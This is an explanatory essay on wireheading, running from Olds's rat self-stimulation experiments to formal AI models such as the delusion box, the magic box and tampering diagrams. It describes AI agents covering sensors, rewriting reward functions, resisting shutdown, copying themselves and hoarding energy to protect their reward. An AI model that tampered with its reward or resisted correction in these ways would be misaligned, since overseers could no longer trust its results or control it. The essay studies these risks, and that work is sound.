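# Wireheading and bliss-maximising agents: why an agent that optimises a pleasure signal might want to spread its code to every computer

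## What is wireheading, and where did the idea come from?

Wireheading means triggering a reward directly instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The word comes from science fiction about people with wires in their brains, which drew on 1950s experiments in which rats pressed a pedal to send current into their own brains. In artificial intelligence, it describes a failure in which a system whose goal is a high score interferes with the scoring, because that may be the easiest way to get one. Writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, disagree about how worrying this is. Some think the machine would become inactive, making it useless but safe, while others expect it to protect the source of its score, which may give it reasons to copy itself onto other computers.

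### The rats

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds put an electrode into a rat's brain, let the animal loose in an enclosure and used a hand-held button to give it quarter-second bursts of current. The rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999). Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats turn on the current themselves by pressing a lever, and reported the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). Thomas Moynihan and Anders Sandberg's *AIs could become reward junkies* (The Next Web, 2021) quotes a rate from that paper of 1,920 presses an hour, or about one every two seconds.

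*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the design. A rat sat in a small box with a pedal. Stepping on the pedal sent current to the tip of the electrode for at most half a second, after which the rat had to let go and press again. It got no other reward for pressing. Without current, rats pressed about 25 times in the first hour (the pedal lay under the only opening, so they stepped on it when they looked out) and five times an hour or less after that. With a rewarding current, they pressed 200 or more times in the first hour, depending on where the electrode sat. Near the front of the forebrain, 200 was typical. In the rear of the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, rates of about 5,000 were common, and one site in the midbrain produced 7,000.

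A rat shut in a small box might press the pedal out of something like a tic, so Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They had not yet felt any current that day, so they must have learned where the pedal was and headed for it. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at the opposite lever. Well-fed rats put up with far more painful shocks to their feet for the current than rats that had gone 24 hours without food did for a meal.

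The early experiments don't support the popular story that the rats died at the lever. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy repeats it in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writing that self-stimulation drove out all interest in food, water, sex and sleep, and killed the animals early. Olds describes a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward even seemed to become satisfied, and one that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times in a whole day of free access. No rats died in the original 1950s experiments, as The Next Web points out, although a 1971 study did seem to show rats starving themselves for the current.

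### Did the rats enjoy it?

Olds soon wrote of "pleasure centers" in the brain, and most later talk of bliss relies on that label. Many neuroscientists now think the label was a mistake. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish *liking*, the pleasure a reward gives, from *wanting*, the motivation to pursue it, though the two usually occur together. Pedal-pressing measures wanting. Researchers measure liking by watching faces, because both rats and human babies lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one.

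When Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats in the hypothalamus in 1991, the rats ate at least four times as much as normal, but the current did not make them lick their lips more at sugar. If anything, they gaped more, as though the sugar tasted bitter. The current could still have produced pleasure unrelated to taste, which a rat can't report, so Berridge and Kringelbach went back to the human cases. In the 1960s and 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath gave patients a button wired to electrodes in their brains, and they pressed it avidly. Heath reported that his best-known patient, a young man recorded as B-19, felt pleasure, but he never quoted him saying so. More recent patients with electrodes in a nearby region usually could not tell whether the current was on. With it on, one of them remarked that he was in Cologne and had never seen the cathedral, and he went to see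 it the day after his operation.

In his last publication, Olds left open whether his electrodes had produced pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach think most published cases don't look pleasurable, but they don't rule out that some electrode produces real pleasure.

Evidence for the split has grown since. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine (a chemical messenger central to motivation) in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats never ate or drank of their own accord, yet they licked their lips as usual when sugar solution reached their mouths. In another experiment, cocaine users pressed a button for a very low dose more often than a button for salt water, while insisting that both gave them nothing. Berridge co-wrote both reviews and helped originate the theory they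 defend, so the reviews aren't independent evidence for it. Still, they cite Parkinson's patients who are apathetic and short of dopamine but rate the taste of chocolate as highly as anyone else does, which is hard to reconcile with the older view.

A signal can drive behaviour relentlessly even if it brings little or no enjoyment. A machine that works for its reward signal may therefore have a different goal from one that works for pleasure.

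### The word

Worries about artificial ecstasy predate the use of electrodes to produce it. In the 1930s, Olaf Stapledon wrote about skullcaps that stimulate the brain and bring down a civilisation. The word "wirehead" comes from a Larry Niven story about a man who dies with a current running into his pleasure centre. The Next Web traces the word to "Death by Ecstasy" (1969), but that was the story's second title. SF Encyclopedia's *Organlegging* lists its first appearance as "The Organleggers", in the January 1969 issue of *Galaxy*.

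It is much less clear who first applied the word to machines. Yampolskiy traces the term to Olds and Milner's rat experiments, then applies it to software without crediting anyone for the extension. Moynihan and Sandberg say only that some AI researchers use it. A confident claim that a particular person brought the term into AI is suspect unless it cites the text in which they did so.

An early and well-documented case of wireheading is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s. It looked for interesting discoveries and could revise its own rules for judging them. Lenat would leave it running overnight and, as Yampolskiy quotes him, often found it "dead" in the morning. Eurisko had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries, and a program that does nothing makes no errors. Another time, a rule appeared that only searched for highly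 rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers. It earned a very high rating because it seemed to have contributed to everything that went well.

### How a machine gets a reward

Most writing about wireheading in machines assumes *reinforcement learning*, a method of training software by trial and error. The *agent* is the program that makes the choices. It takes an *action*, the world changes, and the agent receives a number that measures how well it is doing. That number is the *reward signal*. The rule or program that computes it from what has happened is the *reward function*. Training makes actions that led to more reward more likely in future. (Whether software trained in this way ends up with reward as its goal is a separate and disputed question.)

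What counts is usually the total over time, since an action that earns little now may open the way to a lot later. Two settings decide how the future enters the total. The *horizon* is how far ahead the agent counts: ten steps, a million, or without end. *Discounting* makes later reward worth less than earlier reward. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) for a discount factor between 0 and 1. The agent then tries to maximise

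r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Suppose the reward is 1 at every step forever. With γ at 0.9, the discounted total is 10, and a reward 50 steps away adds about 0.005 to it. With γ at 0.99, the total is 100, and that same reward adds about 0.6. So an agent with γ at 0.9 has almost no stake in what happens to it after step 50, while an agent with γ at 0.99 has a lot to lose.

Now take a robot that cleans a kitchen. A dirt sensor looks at the floor and produces a reading. Whenever the reading falls, the reward function adds a point for each unit of the fall; when the reading rises, nothing happens to the score. The owner hopes that the robot will earn its points by cleaning, but it has other options:

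- It can tip flour on the floor, sweep it up, and tip it out again.
- It can cover the sensor. The reading drops to zero, the points arrive, and the dirt stays where it was. Lifting the cover and putting it back earns them again.
- It can open the program that holds the reward function and change it so that every step yields a million points.

Tipping out flour is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly in a way the designer did not intend. The sensor reads correctly and the program calculates the score as written, but the scoring rule is flawed. Deducting a point for each rise in the reading would fix it, because the robot would then gain nothing by tipping out flour.

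Covering the sensor and rewriting the program are both *reward tampering*, which means changing the reward function, its inputs, or the feedback from people that shapes it. A better rule about dirt does less to prevent this. Even if the rule penalised rises in measured dirt, a robot that covered its sensor and left it covered would be rewarded for one large fall and never penalised for new dirt. A robot that can rewrite its program can replace even a good rule. From here on, *wireheading* means the best-known form of tampering, in which an agent raises its own reward by acting on the mechanism that produces or reports it. The robot does this both when it covers the sensor and when it rewrites the program. AI theorists call their formal model of a device that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs the delusion box.

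Moynihan and Sandberg, however, treat wireheading and reward hacking as two names for the same glitch. Their example is a robot that earns reward for using cleaning fluid and pours the fluid down the sink. On the definitions above, that is only reward hacking, since the robot leaves the scoring alone. The writer Tim Tyler's examples in *The Wirehead Problem* do involve tampering. A machine meant to cool the planet, judged by a set of thermometers, dips the thermometers in liquid nitrogen, much like the covered sensor above. A machine meant to find prime numbers, judged by a counter of primes found, adds to the counter without testing any numbers. The difference matters for spreading because an agent that has taken over its own scoring depends on the hardware that holds the score rather than on the state of the kitchen.

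### Reward, my bliss, anyone's bliss

"An agent that optimises a pleasure signal" can mean at least three different agents.

A *reward-maximiser* aims to maximise the total of its own future reward signal. It need not feel anything. Yampolskiy knew of no method for making a computer feel pleasure or pain as humans do, and saw no reason to think that a system would suffer when it lost points, though he thought that taking points away might provoke a dangerous defence. A *self-regarding bliss-maximiser* aims to maximise its own pleasurable experience. An *impersonal bliss-maximiser* aims to maximise pleasurable experience regardless of whose it is.

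Two hypothetical offers distinguish the reward-maximiser, the self-regarding bliss-maximiser and the impersonal bliss-maximiser. The first is a switch that would hold an agent's reward signal at its maximum for ever but end all its experience. The reward-maximiser would accept, and the self-regarding bliss-maximiser would refuse. The second is a chance for the agent to shut itself down and give its hardware to a stranger who would enjoy it more. Only the impersonal bliss-maximiser would accept. Herbert Franke's novel *The Orchid Cage* describes machines similar to this last type. Engineers built them to make human beings as happy as possible, and the machines eventually reduce humanity to disembodied pleasure centres. A present-day version of the idea is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

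### Why would a wirehead go anywhere?

A wirehead seems at first to be useless but harmless. Eurisko, for example, switched itself off. Yampolskiy reports a common view that a machine able to manufacture its own reward would lose all interest in useful work, so nobody would have a reason to pay for one. Once our robot can write the top score into its own memory, it has no further use for the flour, the floor or its owner.

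But the rats crossed an electrified grid to get the next burst of current to their brains. Tyler makes a similar point about heroin addicts, who trigger their own pleasure directly but still need money for the next dose, sometimes at other people's expense. A robot with a perfect score still needs electricity and functioning memory, and it needs its owner not to switch it off. According to The Next Web, the philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that a very capable machine in this position might put all its ability into protecting the source of its reward from disruption.

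That would explain a wirehead that stays on one computer and defends itself. Copying is harder to explain, at least for the two self-regarding agents, because a copy on another computer gets its own reward or feels its own bliss and adds nothing to the original's.

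## Why would a reward-maximiser interfere with its own reward?

The kitchen robot from the previous section earns points when its sensor detects less dirt. If the robot only wants points, and covering the sensor earns them faster than cleaning does, it has a reason to cover the sensor. This is essentially the classic argument for wireheading. It is harder to explain what the agent has to believe before it tampers, and why it would count points from a covered sensor as real reward.

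### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the argument precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They modelled their agent on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far, and weights each program of n bits by 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward across all of them. No real computer could run AIXI, but it is useful for working out what a perfect reward-maximiser would do, because only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy.

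At each step, Ring and Orseau's agent receives an observation made up of a reward between 0 and 1 and other information about the world. It adds up the reward it expects over a fixed number of steps, weighting each step equally.

The delusion box sits between the agent and the world. It represents any way an agent can alter its own inputs, such as a cover over the robot's dirt sensor. Everything the world sends to the agent passes through the box, and the agent decides what the box does to it. Each action therefore consists of a move in the world and a small program for the box to run. At the start, the program leaves the inputs unchanged.

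The agent can't be sure at first that there is a box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward per step it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Ring and Orseau compare the two choices:

- If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets a reward of 1. If there is no box, assume the worst, which is that it gets nothing. Its expected reward is then at least P.
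- If the agent leaves the box alone and the box exists, it gets r. If there is no box, assume the best, which is that it gets the full 1. Its expected reward is then at most Pr + (1 − P).

Using the box is certainly better when P is greater than Pr + 1 − P. Collecting the terms in P gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects no reward without the box (r = 0) will use it once P passes 0.50. The threshold rises to 0.67 when r is 0.5 and to 0.91 when r is 0.9. The more reward the agent expects without the box, the surer it has to be before using it, because the box can add less.

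These thresholds are upper limits. Ring and Orseau claim that the agent uses the box *no later than* this point, and both of their assumptions about a world without a box favour not using it. If honest work instead earns r whether or not there is a box, trying the box gives a higher expected reward as soon as P is greater than r. That makes little difference to an agent earning 0.9, but an agent earning 0.5 would switch at 0.50 instead of 0.67, and an agent earning nothing would try the box at any probability above zero.

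The derivation doesn't cover how an agent comes to suspect that there is a box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough for P to be as high as the argument requires. That assumption may be fair for AIXI, which considers every possible program from the start. But a real cleaning robot might work for years without finding out what a cover does to its sensor.

AIXI is also limited as a model because, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, it treats itself as outside the world it acts on. Nothing that happens in that world can therefore overwrite its way of choosing. This barely affects the delusion box argument, because AIXI can learn about the box as it would any other part of the world. Claims about an agent that rewrites its own program are less secure. Researchers usually assume that the most obvious way of putting AIXI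 inside its own world would fail, but they haven't proved it.

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) presents a version of the argument without the uncertainty about the box. Rewards again run from 0 to 1. One action tampers with the reward and always yields 1, while the average reward for any action that does the task is capped at some value below 1. An agent that tampers at every step collects the largest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it spends a step on the task, it loses at least the difference between 1 and that cap.

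The proof takes a few lines because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. The agent must have a reliable way to tamper, and tampering must earn more reward than the best possible performance without it. A robot that could earn the maximum reward at every step by cleaning would gain nothing by covering its sensor.

### Which goals lead to the box?

Goals other than reward can also lead an agent to deceive itself. Ring and Orseau also considered a *goal-seeking* agent, which succeeds once its observations match some target. Each step of delay halves the value of success. This agent can program the box to show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success. If faking success takes one step and achieving it takes five, using the box is worthwhile if P is above 1/16.

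The *prediction-seeking* agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Once it thinks the box is more likely than not to exist, it makes the box produce monotonous observations and predicts those.

Both of these agents blind themselves, because they have to replace what the world sends them with something of their own. The reward-maximiser only has to change one number. It can set its reward to 1 and still see everything else, so unlike a drug user, to whom Ring and Orseau compare it, it doesn't lose its ability to reason or to take in information. That matters for how dangerous it could be. (When Ring and Orseau also let the environment overwrite the agent's code, they found that the reward-maximiser could behave exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive.)

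The exception is the *knowledge-seeking* agent, which tries to rule out as many of the worlds consistent with its observations as it can. Observations it wrote itself can confirm at most that its world has a delusion box, which is true of a great many worlds. It has to let real observations through to find out which of those worlds it is in.

Ring and Orseau claim only that this agent won't use the box all the time. Their argument is about a version that already knows how its environment works, and they expect similar behaviour from a version that has to learn this. They call their results "statements" and their support "arguments", because not all of them are theorems with proofs.

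The other three agents judge success by some feature of their own inputs, and the box can supply any such feature. So replacing the robot's points with the goal of a clean floor may not help. If the robot checks the floor by looking at its camera image, it can meet the goal by putting a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a generally intelligent machine. But such agents can go wrong in other ways. John Aslanides built small working versions of several AIXI-like agents for his master's thesis, *AIXIJS* (2016). Two of his three knowledge-seekers got stuck next to a source of random noise, which was always unpredictable but which they learned nothing from.

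### The judge and the sensor

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a chess example to show where the incentive comes from. A judge watches the board and awards 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent sees only its sensor's reading of the award. The reading normally matches the award, but an agent that can modify its sensor can make them differ.

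Suppose the agent gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and wins four games in five. If it plays, it can expect an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If it fixes its sensor to report a win every time, it can expect 1. The judge's opinion doesn't affect this calculation, because the agent is maximising the reward it receives.

Everitt and Hutter contrast this with a *utility agent*, which values the state of the board directly, at 1 if it has won and −1 if it has lost. Changing the sensor doesn't move the pieces, so this agent gains nothing by it. They compare the difference to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you the most pleasant delusions while making you useless to the outside world. The reward-maximiser would enter the machine, but the utility agent would not.

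Everitt and Hutter don't think this settles the matter, because someone has to specify what the utility agent should value in terms that fit the agent's own model of the world. That is manageable for chess but may be very hard for a goal like "make humans happy". People use reward largely because of this difficulty, since they can give a high reward when they are pleased and leave the agent to work out why.

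One objection is that an intelligent agent might understand that its reward was meant as a message about the board or the floor. Why wouldn't it pursue what the message is about?

### The magic box

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reply that the agent can't learn from its observations that this is what it is supposed to do. If people send a large reward because something in the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

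Their main example is a magic box (unrelated to the delusion box) that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. The example assumes that the problem of measuring what people want is solved, so bad measurement can't explain anything that still goes wrong. A camera points at the magic box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

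Michael Cohen explains what happens next in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent tries to learn what its reward depends on, and at least two hypotheses fit its experience. Its reward might equal the number on the magic box or the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further from the agent than the camera is. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so no amount of past data favours either hypothesis.

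But the agent can test the magic-box hypothesis by writing a number on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera. If the reward matches that number, the hypothesis is false. The equipment sets the reward from the camera's image, so the reward will match, and the agent will learn that its reward depends on what the camera records. The best way to get more reward is then to control what the camera records.

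One of the interviewers suggested holding up the paper a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the designers need some way to tell it, such as a button they press when a reward is false. The agent can then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera sees *when nobody is pressing the button*. This version of the camera hypothesis is slightly more complicated, but it still fits everything the agent has observed. Cohen didn't rule out that enough fixes like this could make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to look into it.

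### What has to be true

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a summary of the paper for general readers, extends the conclusion to any reinforcement learning agent that can intervene in its own feedback, given a handful of plausible assumptions. In the interview, Cohen lists six:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a human would.
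2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, and so understands the value of finding things out.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers had in mind.
4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent could gain from them.
5. If the agent has enough ways to act on the world, some course of action would probably give it the power to secure its reward.
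6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent, such as humanity, in any contest it is possible to win.

An agent that meets the first four conditions will experiment and then want control of the camera. The fifth and sixth conditions are about whether it can get that control if humans oppose it, which is much harder than holding up a piece of paper. Someone could therefore reject both and still expect wireheading.

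The assumption that the agent has no overwhelming bias looks like the weakest of the four needed for wireheading. Cohen agrees that it fails for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler idea than "I am on planet Earth, where a computer is simulating a chess game and rewards me when it judges that I have won." A chess program would have no reason to consider the second idea and would find it hard to test through chess moves.

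Cohen thinks the bias shrinks when an agent must understand computers and cameras anyway to do its work, since the camera hypothesis then adds little to what it already believes. That seems plausible, but it rests on a judgement about which ideas are simple for a machine, and this could vary with how people build and train it.

Whether an experiment is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step by honest work, a test would make it lose one step's reward, and it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the paper trick will raise its reward to 1 from then on. The test then has an expected gain of 0.04 for every remaining step, which makes up for the lost reward after 15 steps. The test is therefore worthwhile for an agent that looks a thousand steps ahead, but not for one that looks only five ahead. Cohen accepts that a sufficiently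 short-sighted agent wouldn't behave as he describes, and says that such agents are already in use.

Rational planning isn't guaranteed either, as Cohen has himself designed an agent that deliberately violates that assumption. But he doubts that anyone would build one by accident, and expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that plan rationally. That leaves the assumption about forming hypotheses, which is hard to deny for an agent that is supposed to handle unfamiliar tasks. Someone who plays a series of new video games has to guess what scores points in each one, and an agent that couldn't do the same wouldn't get far. (Some critics reject the starting point, and deny that training produces agents that want reward in the first place.)

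### Following the arrows

Cohen and his co-authors argue about what an advanced agent would come to believe. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, leave beliefs aside and look at how the system fits together. They draw diagrams in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first can affect the second. For the kitchen robot, a simplified diagram would contain three routes from what the robot does to the reward it gets:

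- action → dirt on the floor → sensor reading → reward
- action → sensor reading → reward
- action → reward function → reward

The owner wants the robot to earn its reward by cleaning the floor. Covering the sensor changes the reading without removing any dirt, and rewriting the program changes the reward function.

Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an *instrumental goal* to make something happen if it can do so and this would increase the reward it observes. So influencing the sensor can only be an instrumental goal if a chain of arrows runs from the robot's action, through the sensor, to the reward. For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent whose actions can affect the sensor and the reward function, such chains exist for both, so they conclude that the agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with either.

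The paper says "may" because an arrow only shows that one thing can affect another. The effect might be too small to matter, or might lower the reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive to tamper, but can't prove that one exists. One exception in the paper is a reward function that already gives the maximum in every situation, so the agent has no reason to change it. The paper's design remedies mostly work by removing the chain of arrows.

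The diagram doesn't mark one route as work and the others as cheating. Everitt and colleagues point out that a standard description of an environment and its rewards isn't enough to identify tampering. You also have to know which part of the environment serves as the reward function and what the designers assumed about it. A reward-maximiser that compares the routes by how much reward they bring has no reason to care which ones count as cheating.

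Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The agent is supposed to collect diamonds, but its reward function at first mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the mistake. The grid also has two squares that change the reward function when the agent steps on them. One switches the reward for rocks between −1 and +1, and the other does the same for diamonds.

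An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by setting the rewards for both diamonds and rocks to +1 and moving them all into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it would get 3 points per step. An agent with the correct reward function and only the diamond in the goal area would get 1.

In another version, the agent fakes the input to its reward function instead of changing the function. It can see only four squares at a time and can add pictures of diamonds to its view, like taping them to a camera lens. It gets the highest reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

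When the agent and the reward function share a camera, an agent that covers the lens with pictures can't see where it is going. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can fool that one and still see, so its overall incentive to tamper is stronger. The agent then resembles Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser, which could change its reward without changing its other observations.

The diagrams show where an agent could gain by tampering, but a trained agent won't necessarily do what gains it the most. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, on two tasks that included a reward the agents could top up themselves. This reward was capped, and solving the task was the better strategy at every setting the researchers checked, but the agents topped up the reward and left the task unsolved.

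The result comes from only two tasks, and nine of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses were wrong. Still, these agents tampered when tampering didn't bring the most reward, which doesn't fit the classic argument that an agent tampers because it has correctly worked out that doing so brings the most reward.

### A tile that sets the reward

Aslanides's thesis demonstrates the classic argument with an agent that plans ahead. AIXIjs, his collection of AIXI-like agents, runs in a web browser and puts the agents in small mazes of square tiles. In the basic maze, the agent has to find the tile with a dispenser that gives out reward some of the time.

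For the wireheading demonstration, Aslanides added a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once it does, its reward is always the largest whole number that JavaScript, the programming language he used, can safely handle. This is about 10¹⁶, far more than the agent could get by following the rules.

The agent plans six steps ahead. At first, it searches the maze for the dispenser, as it should. Once the special tile is within six steps, it stops searching and heads straight for the tile.

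Aslanides put the tile there and made its reward enormous, so the demonstration doesn't show how often a real system would find such an opportunity. It does show that an agent needs neither great intelligence nor a long planning horizon to choose tampering when tampering is this easy. The agent compares plans by the reward they lead to, and it chooses one that includes the tile because that plan leads to the most reward, not because it dislikes work or has a special interest in its sensors.

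After that, as Aslanides puts it, "every action is bliss", and the agent loses interest in doing anything useful. It also has no need to defend its altered sensors, because nothing in the maze can change them back.

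## Once its reward is at the maximum, why would the agent not stop?

Unlike the agent in Aslanides's maze, the kitchen robot could lose its maximum reward, because its owner may come home and take the cover off the dirt sensor. The robot can't increase its reward at this step, but it is trying to maximise the total over all the steps it looks ahead to, and it can expect a larger total if the cover is more likely to stay on.

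### An agent that only wants to survive

Ring and Orseau made this point formally with an agent that can die. In their original delusion box argument, nothing could change the agent's code, so the agent risked nothing by using the box. In the second half of their paper, the code is part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it. At each step, the agent also chooses its own code for the next step, and the environment returns the code that will actually run.

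For comparison, they define a *survival agent*, which scores 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 at every other step.

They then take a simple case in which only two programs can ever run: the reward-maximiser's own code and a "simpleton" that takes the same action every time and makes the box output 0. The original code does best by setting the box to output 1, so the reward is 1 while that code runs and 0 while the simpleton runs. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, which is also how the survival agent scores outcomes. Since both agents look equally far ahead, they rank every plan in the same order and behave identically, although survival is not part of the reward-maximiser's goal.

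Ring and Orseau think this has a more general meaning, and that real agents with access to such a box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". Several features of the special case matter, though:

- With only two programs, any change to the code is a disaster. If a third program also kept the box at 1, the agent could let it take over and lose nothing, so it would be protecting its reward and not its code as such.
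- The agent can still see the true reward in another part of its observations. Faking its score costs it no information about approaching threats.
- The result is for an agent that already knows how its environment works. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it. They also argue that a learning survival agent will stop exploring in some environments. If one action has briefly wiped its code in the past, it may never try that action again, even after the danger has gone.
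- An infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the code. The agent can lose its code, but it can't run out of electricity or wear out.

That last feature makes the model a poor guide to what a real machine would need. We also can't infer from the equivalence how a survival agent would survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent looking for somewhere safe to use its box might hide, eliminate threats or negotiate, which would affect everyone else very differently.

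### How much is safety worth?

A small calculation shows how strong the motive is. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step, but after each step there is a probability h that it loses its reward for good and gets 0 from then on. Let γ be its discount factor and V the total it expects. It gets 1 now, and with probability 1 − h it faces the same situation at the next step, which it discounts by γ:

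V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V

Solving for V gives

V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

| Discount factor γ | h = 0.01 | h = 0.001 | h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 909 | 10,000 |

With γ at 0.99, cutting the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 raises the expected total from about 50 to 91. For an agent with γ at 0.5, the same cut barely changes the total. Both agents already have the maximum reward and face the same risk, so the difference comes entirely from how heavily they discount future reward. If they had to go without reward and face the old risk while building the protection, the first agent would accept up to 29 steps of this and the second would accept none.

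A risk of h per step roughly halves the agent's expected total reward when h is about 1 − γ, so a very patient agent has reason to care about dangers that a less patient one could ignore. At γ = 0.9999, an agent with a 1 in 1,000 risk per step expects less than a tenth of the total it would expect without that risk.

The formula assumes the agent earns no reward after the loss. If the owner only takes off the cover and the robot goes back to earning 0.6 per step by cleaning, the same cut in risk is worth about 16 to the patient agent instead of 41. The agent therefore has less reason to defend the cover than to avoid being scrapped.

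### Where zero sits on the scale

Being scrapped is the worst outcome only because rewards run from 0 to 1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death for AIXI-like agents as receiving no more observations, and proves that such an agent values death exactly as it would a reward of 0 for ever. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it has something better to do, but if they are always negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

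This is odd, because adding a constant to every reward normally makes no difference to which plan an agent prefers. Here it does, because death stays at 0 while everything else moves. Take one point off every reward, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0. A successful wirehead now gets 0 per step, the same as if it were dead, and has no reason to resist the off switch. It would still resist an owner who wanted to put it back to work at −0.4 per step. (Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that a suicidal agent might destroy itself before it became dangerously intelligent, but they warn that it would be a safety risk too.)

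Another of their results weakens the survival motive in a different way. AIXI never observes its own death, so each time it survives a risky step, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. Its estimate of the risk of death on the path it is following tends to zero, even if the real risk doesn't. An agent with such a low estimate would see little point in protecting itself.

This false confidence has limits. AIXI can keep believing that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. An agent can also learn from threats it survives. If the owner lifts the cover and the robot's reward drops, the robot observes the drop and can plan to prevent another.

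### Omohundro's drives

An agent doesn't have to be a wirehead to want to protect itself. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot that wants to win chess games. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) points out that an unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, since a goal that is only about chess puts no negative weight on murder.

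The robot has the same reason to toughen its body and guard its software against intruders. It may also keep copies of itself elsewhere as protection. It wants resources such as computing power and money because they help it win. Getting them early is better, since it can use them for longer and keep rivals from having them.

Omohundro derives all this for rational agents, but real agents may be less consistent. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examines the messiness of human motives as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory.

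Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess robot whose goal is to make the register that counts its wins as large as possible. It can increase the register directly, without playing. Omohundro discusses self-protection separately, but the drive to protect itself still applies to this robot, even though it can do without chess books and opponents.

"As large as possible" also means that this robot never reaches a maximum. A 64-bit register can count to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and every added bit doubles the limit, so more memory always allows a higher score. An agent with an uncapped reward therefore wants resources to increase its reward, while an agent whose reward can't exceed 1 wants them only to keep it at 1.

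### Can the agent ever be safe enough?

In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Michael Cohen argues that even an agent with a capped reward can always use more energy to build "an ever-more-secure fortress for its sensors", and always will. It would use an extraordinary amount of energy to guard the sensors against a comet strike. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that, subject to their assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

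In the table, at γ = 0.99, reducing the risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds about 8 to the expected total, and removing it completely adds another 1. The gains shrink quickly, and a person would eventually stop because the energy has better uses. This agent has no other use for it, so even a reduction of one in a billion is worth having if the agent gives up nothing it values to get it.

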